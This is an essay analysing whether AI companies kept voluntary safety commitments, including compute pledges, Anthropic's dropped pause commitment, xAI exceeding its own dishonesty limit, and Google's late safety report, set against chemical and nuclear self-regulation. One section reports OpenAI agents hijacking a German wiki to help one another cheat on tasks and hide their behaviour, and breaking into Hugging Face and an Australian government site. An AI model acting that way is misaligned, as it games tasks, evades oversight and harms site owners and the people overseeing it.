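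*Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2024) considers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace's objection that Scanlon's account of promising is circular. Roughly, the person promised something has reason to feel assured because the promiser has an obligation, but the promiser has that obligation only because the other person feels assured. Encarnacion thinks Scanlon can answer this objection, but finds another serious fault, which is that the account wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. A notorious liar is a natural example, since nobody feels assured by what he says. Similarly, a company with a bad enough reputation could no longer make a binding promise, and so could not break one. A test for companies should therefore depend on whether the company invited people to count on it, even if sceptics declined.

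With that correction, Scanlon's account suggests six questions to ask about an alleged breach:

- Whom did the company assure, and who spoke for it?
- What did it lead them to expect?
- When was it due?
- Did the company do it?
- If not, did it have an adequate excuse, or give warning early enough for people to change their plans?
- Who relied on the assurance, and what did they lose?

A breach of trust requires that people relied on the company, but a company can break a promise that nobody relied on. A company can also breach trust without making a promise, by knowingly leaving people with a false expectation.

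### Access for British testers

The British government announced in 2023 that AI companies would open their models to its experts. In June, Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. The Bletchley summary followed in November and did not name the companies.

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not given the UK institute access to their models before release. People close to the matter told its reporters that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their forthcoming models, and that Anthropic had released new models in March without doing so. Google DeepMind had come closest, by letting the institute test its most capable Gemini models before their full release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very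 difficult to implement. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

It is hard to prove that any company broke a promise here, because the wording comes from the British government, not the companies, and "early or priority access" might also mean access at release, ahead of other customers. If there was a promise, Clark's point would excuse a company that met an unexpected obstacle, but not one that agreed to the tests without working out how to run them. Clegg's objection is an even weaker excuse, since Meta knew in 2023 how many jurisdictions there were.

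The companies are more open to criticism for their silence. Sunak announced their commitments, and his government built an institute that needed access to their models. If they thought he had overstated those commitments, they could have corrected him before others relied on what he said. On that view, they betrayed some trust even if they broke no promise. The delay in giving access was short in at least one case, because Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing it in June 2024.

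### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI made a more precise promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years.

OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power was hard to check. Suppose it had secured 100 units by July 2023. It then had to provide 20 units by July 2027. An even pace would be 5 units a year, but the promise also allowed for 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. OpenAI didn't say whether it was promising chips, which researchers could use for the whole four years, or a fixed quantity of processing, which they might use up in months. It also didn't disclose how much computing power it had secured,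 so outsiders could not work out what 20 per cent came to.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20 per cent.

In the summer of 2024, after five US senators had asked about the pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He said OpenAI had made the same commitment in July 2023. The original announcement partly supports him, because it described the new team as the company's main research bet and said many other teams would contribute.

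Altman's version still differs from the original. It replaces research on controlling very capable systems with "safety efforts", which could include routine work such as training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. It also drops the words "to date". If he meant 20 per cent of everything OpenAI now has, the company has now promised far more computing power than it did in 2023, but for a much broader purpose.

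Strictly speaking, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its original promise, so nobody can yet show that the company has broken it. People who joined the team because of the pledge have a stronger complaint about trust, because they needed the computing power while they worked there. A large allocation in the fourth year would not help them.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and other companies modelled their safety frameworks on it. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause.

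Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Some stronger safeguards that it had promised to adopt on its own are now recommendations for the whole industry. It describes its goals for further improvement as "not hard commitments", though it will publicly grade its progress on them.

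Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping the company's model training would not help anyone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes him as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues more fully that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if a careful one pauses and the others continue, the least careful set the pace. It adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

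Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a second defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces that warning through the earlier versions. In 2023 the warning covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

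The critics reply that Anthropic's staff described the policy as much firmer than this. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, told a sceptic that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were very clear. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Hubinger answered that he had only described where the lines were, and had not said that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily think the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

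Anthropic did not fail to pause when a pause was due. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which it stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It changed the promise in advance and explained why, as the Seoul commitments allow. But the timing also makes it harder to defend the change by pointing to the old warning about competitors, because Anthropic did not wait until a rival passed a threshold without strong safeguards. It relied instead on its general power to revise the policy. A reader could fairly expect a company to use that power to improve its tests or adjust a threshold. If the power also covers removing the central commitment, the policy gave people very little assurance.

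Anthropic promised in Seoul to hold back a model if it cannot keep the model's risk below a threshold, and rewriting its own policy does not release it from that promise. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so Anthropic has some room to reconcile the rewritten policy with the promise.

The evidence that people relied on the commitment is mixed. One critic wrote that people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Anthropic failed to assure him, but it made the same public commitment to him as to everyone else.

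Some critics think Anthropic should not have made the commitment but was right to drop it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that announcing the change showed more integrity than silently breaking the promise later would have. He still thinks Anthropic should face consequences, because people relied on its promises and breaking them makes future coordination between companies and governments harder. This harm concerns those who see promising as a social practice, because it extends to companies that have kept their word.

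Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to prefer it to the alternatives. One alternative was for Anthropic to pause and, in its own view, fall behind. Another was to keep the commitment and use the exception for competitors, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund agree with the critics that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. That failure supports a charge of breach of trust, at least towards people its staff had assured directly.

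The promise also keeps changing, which makes it hard to rely on. Anthropic lists the revisions in a public log, and by 8 July 2026 the promise had reached version 3.4.

### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1

Elon Musk's company xAI departed from its policy without rewriting it first, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch. On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework that made deploying a model conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of questions that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes but gives the true answer when asked neutrally, its response to the tourist counts as a lie.

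A week later xAI announced a model for writing software. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI acknowledged that this was higher than the rate for its earlier model Grok 4, but did not mention that it was also above the framework's limit.

xAI gave three reasons for not being concerned. It expected people to use the model for programming and not widely as a general assistant. It suggested that the high rate might partly result from safety training that taught the model to answer any question that showed no clear criminal intent. It also judged the overall risk of misuse and loss of control to be low, because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, answers that xAI's limit made no exception for a model's purpose or abilities.

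A better defence is in the framework's final section, where xAI wrote that the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. For example, it might release a model with dangerous hacking skills to certain trusted parties if this helped defenders more than attackers. But xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 to customers generally, and did not cite this passage in the model card.

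This is the clearest breach of a stated rule among the five cases. xAI set a numerical limit that applied at deployment, and the model exceeded it in xAI's own test. xAI then repeated the limit in its next framework, dated 30 December 2025. The possible harm is much less clear. Stein-Perlman considers MASK almost irrelevant to catastrophic risk, because a model that secretly pursued its own goals could behave honestly in such a test. People who relied on the framework may have lost little protection, but they learned that xAI would release a model that exceeded the company's own limit.

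Whether xAI hid what it had done is also debatable. Stein-Perlman told The Information that the company was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly", but xAI published the result that let him find the violation. The model card for Grok 4 is better evidence of quiet conduct. xAI removed the card's mention of the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester without announcing the edit or changing the card's date. Stein-Perlman did not know why xAI had made the change.

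### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, took over a largely dormant German wiki for programmers and used it to help one another cheat on tasks and hide their behaviour. Reuters broke the story on 4 September. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The officials had kept quiet while executives dealt with another incident, in which the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Four people said that some investigators wanted a wider inquiry into the agents' behaviour but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

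OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then confirmed the wiki incident in a post on X, without saying when it had learned of it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident earlier because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

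On the evidence so far, it is hard to name a promise that OpenAI broke. The companies' earlier promises did not cover incident notices, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found that the case did not fit neatly into the categories of the European code that OpenAI had signed. OpenAI had often published research on misalignment, but that did not commit it to continue.

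The missing standard does not explain why OpenAI waited for a journalist, since a company can report things voluntarily. The claim that the behaviour was familiar is also a weak defence to the people who ran the wiki. They were deleting the agents' pages in June, and could not have learned from a general paper about misbehaving models whose agents these were or how to stop them.

After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar also wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. After a refusal, unlike a false denial, the questioner at least knows not to assume there is nothing to report. But the refusal left the representatives without information they had plainly said they needed. If OpenAI officials already knew about the wiki when they refused, the charge of concealment is strong even without a broken promise.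 The public evidence does not settle whether they did.

OpenAI changed its practice within two weeks of the Reuters story. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six other cases, the earliest from October 2025. It admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*) and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report. Any employee can now flag a case and ask for its publication, though technical staff decide whether to publish. Outsiders now have a commitment to hold OpenAI to, which they lacked in the spring.

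### From late to concealed

The table grades breaches by how much they leave people without. Someone waiting for a late report will eventually get it, but someone who doesn't know about an incident can't ask for a report. The grades don't measure dishonesty, and a company that openly abandons a promise may have been more honest than one that quietly redefines it.

When a promise has no deadline, people can disagree even about whether a company was late in keeping it. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing its safety tests, although the company had agreed in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. xAI published the model card in August, more than a month after the release, but the Seoul text does not specify when such information is due. The delay to xAI's safety framework is harder to dispute, because the company's draft of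 February 2025 planned an update "within three months" and the update took six months.

| Grade | What the company does | Examples | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Delivers after the due date, or after people needed it | British testers' access in 2024; xAI's safety framework; by critics' accounts, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's notice to Australia | Whether companies had promised British testers access before release; the delay to xAI's framework is not in doubt |
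| Thin | Delivers on time but leaves out something readers need | The Grok Code Fast 1 card, in which xAI did not say whether the model met its limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | Whether xAI owed readers this, since it said only that it "may" publish such results |
| Redefined | Keeps the promise in name but changes its terms | OpenAI's 20 per cent | Whether the terms changed; OpenAI says it always meant safety work across the company |
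| Abandoned | Drops the promise, or sets it aside for one release | Anthropic's commitment to pause; xAI's limit on dishonesty | Whether Anthropic's power to revise covered so large a change; whether xAI's framework allowed an exception |
| Concealed | Keeps back something that others justifiably expected to learn | The German wiki | Whether OpenAI had any duty to report it, and when its leaders knew |

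## How often are voluntary promises kept?

There is no reliable overall figure. In the fullest study, of the White House commitments, researchers found public evidence that companies had kept a little over half of their promises. By a later count, two-thirds of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so. Companies most often kept the least demanding promises. Studies of older industries suggest that getting companies to keep the more demanding ones takes outside inspection and some kind of penalty.

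### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the fifteen companies that joined the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 smaller promises, following the original wording, and gave a company one point for each promise if they found public evidence that the company had kept it. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and promise. They agreed on 76 per cent, and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion. The only funding they declare is a Stanford fellowship.

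OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 per cent. The table shows how it got them.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | What the researchers did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 of 4 | |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect threats from insiders |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 2 of 2 | |
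| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | A full account of the model's limitations; a statement of its appropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | A trust and safety team with real authority or resources |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Help for citizens to understand AI |
| Total | 25 of 30 | |

Some of these scoring decisions could have gone the other way. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for public education about AI, but Wang and colleagues gave no point for it because its stated purpose covered what AI can do but not its limits or effects. With that point, OpenAI would have scored 87 per cent. They were more generous about safety research, giving OpenAI the point for writing a safety framework even though in 2024 it had dissolved the team to which it promised 20 per cent of its computing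 power. Under the White House text, companies had only to advance safety research, a promise so vague that it is very hard to break.

Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for any constructive step, even if a company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. The researchers doubted whether commitments this broad mean much.

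The companies received 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3 per cent, though Wang and colleagues give 52 per cent in one version of their abstract. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had joined only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Scores varied widely between promises. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. All sixteen also got a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Microsoft and Nvidia published some safety results but got no point because they left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the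 government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 per cent in their abstract, with eleven companies at zero, but the scores in their final table average 23 per cent, with ten companies at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which got all three points by default because the researchers did not think it built frontier models.

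A zero for security is hard to interpret, since a company may have good protections and prefer not to describe them. The researchers accept this, but point out that for each of the three security promises, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. The others could probably have disclosed more without helping attackers.

Points by default also raised the scores for marking AI-generated content, the commitment with the highest average, at 92 per cent. Companies whose main models produce no sound or images received all four points. Nvidia scored 15 of 30 points, or 50 per cent. Without the four default points and the promises they relate to, it would have 11 of 26, or 42 per cent. The overall average also depends on how the commitments are weighted. Public reporting counts for seven points, and rewards for outsiders count for two. If all eight commitments counted equally,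 the average for the sixteen companies would be 49 per cent.

A larger problem is that the scores measure what companies disclosed. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything, so a company with a zero elsewhere may have kept its promise in private. A company could also earn a point by describing a practice it followed badly or not at all. These errors matter more if companies' reports are getting worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that frontier developers were disclosing less and that independent tests did not always confirm what they reported.

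The scores also do not show whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. The early signatories may have taken the commitments more seriously, but six of the seven also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the largest developers. Those six averaged 74 per cent. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37 per cent, the same as the lowest score in the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early companies' ordinary business was closer to what they had promised. They could not test this because they did not score companies that had refused to sign, or the signatories as they were before July 2023.

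### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a document exists. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that month that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework and six that had signed but had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two-thirds of the listed companies had therefore published a framework, but this includes those that published late. The list omits IBM and Samsung, which had also signed.

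A vague framework commits a company to little. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For example, a framework should state the greatest risk the company will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent and marked a framework down for phrases such as "may consider" in place of "will".

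Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33 and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. The researchers acknowledge that their standard is aspirational, because other industries had decades to develop these practices. But they calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied its competitors' best existing practices, so inexperience can't explain the whole gap. One possible conflict of interest is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third.

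These scores measure how much a company promised, and a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI then released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds in tests of hacking ability, according to figures that Stelling and colleagues take from AI Lab Watch. The final version of the framework, in August, left the thresholds out. If xAI had adopted the draft as written, it would have had to explain the release of Grok 4.

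A tally of kept promises would therefore favour a company that worded its promises cautiously over one that set itself a demanding standard and sometimes missed it. The rankings also depend heavily on what the graders look at. Stelling and colleagues, who read only the frameworks, put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent to 20. AI Lab Watch also considers companies' research and model cards, and gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

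### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest of these assessments. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew and deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential.

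Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Eight of the nine companies had also received grades in the previous edition, in December 2025. Since then, one company's grade had risen, four had fallen and three had stayed the same, though the institute had also added two indicators and one expert.

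The three leading companies all got their best grades for sharing information. Anthropic got a B+ and the other two got a B-, while no other company got more than a D+. But none of the three got more than a D+ for their plans to control AI systems more capable than people. They seem to be better at telling the public about their safety work than at convincing experts that the work is enough.

A company can get a low grade without breaking a promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no framework, but they did not sign the Seoul commitments. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) did sign, and the Future of Life Institute reports that neither had published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

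The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's change was the most public. One expert noted that OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier versions. Even if none of them strictly broke a promise, a government cannot safely plan around a pledge that four leading developers have weakened within a few years. When every company makes its safeguards depend on its rivals', one company can lower the standard for all of them by weakening its own.

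OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in its questionnaire answers that outside testers had finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Whether this was too late under the Seoul commitments depends on what counts as deployment. The tests came too late to inform the decision to deploy if wide use within the company counts, but they may have been on time if only release to customers does.

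The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for strict regulation of advanced AI. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. When an earlier edition of the index came out in 2025, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in its *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for legally binding standards. The experts are independent volunteers, but several of them share the institute's concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because those companies' customers add their own safety controls.

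This background affects some findings more than others. A less worried panel might well have given Anthropic a B, but it would still have found no framework from Mistral and could have compared the old and new versions of the pause pledges. The institute also acknowledges that, whichever experts it chooses, it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true.

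### Chemicals and nuclear power

Researchers have better evidence from older industries, where they could compare companies that made promises with companies that did not. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The trade association of American chemical manufacturers responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In its early years members assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

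In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tracked the toxic emissions of American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Plants had to report these emissions to the government whether or not their owners belonged to Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme. King and Lenox compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members tended to pollute more than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly once the programme was running.

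A count of kept promises could easily miss that companies outside a voluntary programme improved more than its members. Suppose members cut their emissions from 100 to 80 while non-members cut theirs from 100 to 70. Anyone who looked only at the members would see a 20 per cent improvement and might credit the programme, although non-members did better. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments have the same weakness, since they cover only signatories.

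King and Lenox's explanation is that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want its good name but don't intend to pay for the improvements. It is unclear whether this has happened in AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, got poor grades in the AI Safety Index, but so did xAI and Mistral, which signed. King and Lenox measured pollution but not accidents, which Responsible Care was also meant to prevent.

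American nuclear operators had more success with self-regulation, according to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, inspect and grade every plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but in the period Rees studied, its president showed them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting each year, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The industry's insurer also required operators to be members.

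Rees did not think embarrassment was enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The owner acted on its warnings only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

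Rees's evidence is weaker than King and Lenox's in one respect. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so he had no non-members to compare them with, and the government was tightening its own rules in the same years. He could therefore show how INPO influenced particular companies, but not how much safer it made the industry overall.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) covers more companies. It examines American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to looking for their own violations and reporting them to the government. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had a poor record of obeying the law or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties.

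The finding about threats may be compatible with the argument that companies keep promises to avoid something worse. Inspection raises every company's chance of being caught, whereas a threat meant to make companies sign may bring in reluctant ones, which do the minimum once the official has moved on. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

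The table compares the conditions in the two industries with those in AI.

| Condition | Chemicals, 1989–96 | Nuclear power after 1979 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see results | Yes, in emissions figures that plants had to report | Yes, through inspections by INPO and the regulator | Partly, through companies' own reports and some outside tests |
| The industry can punish a member that falls short | Not in practice | Yes, through pressure from peers and the insurer | No |
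| A regulator can act against one company | Yes, under pollution law, but not for breaking the programme's codes | Yes, by shutting a plant | In some places, mainly through fines |
| Companies compete with one another | Yes | Very little, since most utilities had a local monopoly | Intensely |

Like the nuclear operators, AI companies are few, know one another's work well, and could all be damaged by a disaster at one of them. The Frontier Model Forum lets the largest developers share information about risks, but it does not inspect or grade its members. The external auditors in the White House Accord of 2026 are more like INPO's inspectors, but they report to each company's own board, so chief executives will not see how their companies compare with rivals.

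The legal backing is also weaker than it was for nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is small for a company racing to release a model, and a much weaker deterrent than the power to shut a plant. An AI company that delays a release may also lose customers within weeks, whereas a nuclear operator that stopped for repairs did not lose its customers to a neighboring utility.

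Short and Toffel's result about past conduct suggests that officials should expect least from companies that have already broken their promises. Mistral never published the framework it had promised, and xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. Neither company answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in 2026.

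## How do governments respond when a disclosure comes late?

Governments have responded more strongly to intrusions into their own systems than to broken promises. When Google released its most capable model in 2025 without the safety report it had promised, the best-known political protest in Britain was a letter organised by a campaign group. In 2026 OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website. OpenAI had never promised Australia that it would report such incidents, but the prime minister called the company's chief executive to complain, set up a taskforce and announced plans for a new regulator.

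### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, an account of the case by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that anyone could use the model for free from the first day, under the name Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental.

Google explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that experimental releases let the company put out a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before its production launch. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results at that launch. But TIME points out that a few days earlier Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users because it wanted to get the model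 "into more people's hands asap".

Releasing a model in stages is reasonable, but the reasons for it do little to justify Google's delay. A developer learns things from a small group of users that it can't learn in the laboratory, and a report on the finished model is more useful than one on a draft. But Google's group was not small, and the test results already existed. Doshi's rule would also let a company put off its report for as long as it kept the label.

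Journalists at Fortune asked about the report before the politicians did. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, told them on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it still had not appeared. The company also did not answer when they asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing, though it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

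Nolan and Kahn counted three promises that Google appeared to have broken: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, and a voluntary code of conduct from the G7 group of large democracies. The G7 code, which Google accepted in October 2023, also calls for public reports on advanced systems. The White House commitments are the hardest for Google to evade because they cover "public releases", so they apply regardless of what counts as deployment. But the president who obtained them had left office, and his successor's vice-president, JD Vance, had just told a summit in Paris that pro-growth policies should come before AI safety. The US government was therefore unlikely to complain.

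Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, and eight according to TIME, which found only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google concluded there that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report seems to have followed in late June.

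The public used Google's model for nearly five weeks before learning that it was noticeably better at hacking than its predecessors. The finding was reassuring on the whole, and no one has shown that the delay hurt anybody. But if the finding had been alarming, people outside Google would have had to wait just as long to learn of it.

### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The group had also organised a street protest over the release, and its volunteers had emailed members of parliament asking them to sign the letter. The press reported 60 signatories, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, from more than ten parties. They included a former defence secretary, Lord Browne of Ladyton, and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron.

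The list is less impressive when broken down by legislature. Only 14 of the signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. Another 22 were peers or bishops in the House of Lords, and the remaining 27 belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which do not hold ministers in London to account.

The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and called this "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The Seoul text had left "deployment" undefined, and the signatories' main argument was that a frontier model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever its maker calls it. One signatory, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that sells a vehicle and asks the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

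"Deployment" is better read as including the public release of an experimental model. People want to know about a model's dangers before strangers start using it, and strangers can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The signatories could also have made part of their case without this reading, because the promise in paragraph VIII to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks does not mention deployment. Google had declined to explain this when journalists asked.

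The letter was less fair about what Google had published since. It mentions the "minimal" card of April but not the 17 pages of test results that Google added twelve days later or the technical report in June. By the end of August, the main remaining gap was the identity of the outside testers. PauseAI was somewhat more careful in its own account of the case. There it accused Google of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, but of violating only the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

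The letter made three demands of Google:

- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
- publish a timetable for releasing safety reports on all future models;
- for each release, name the government agencies and independent testers involved and say when they did their tests.

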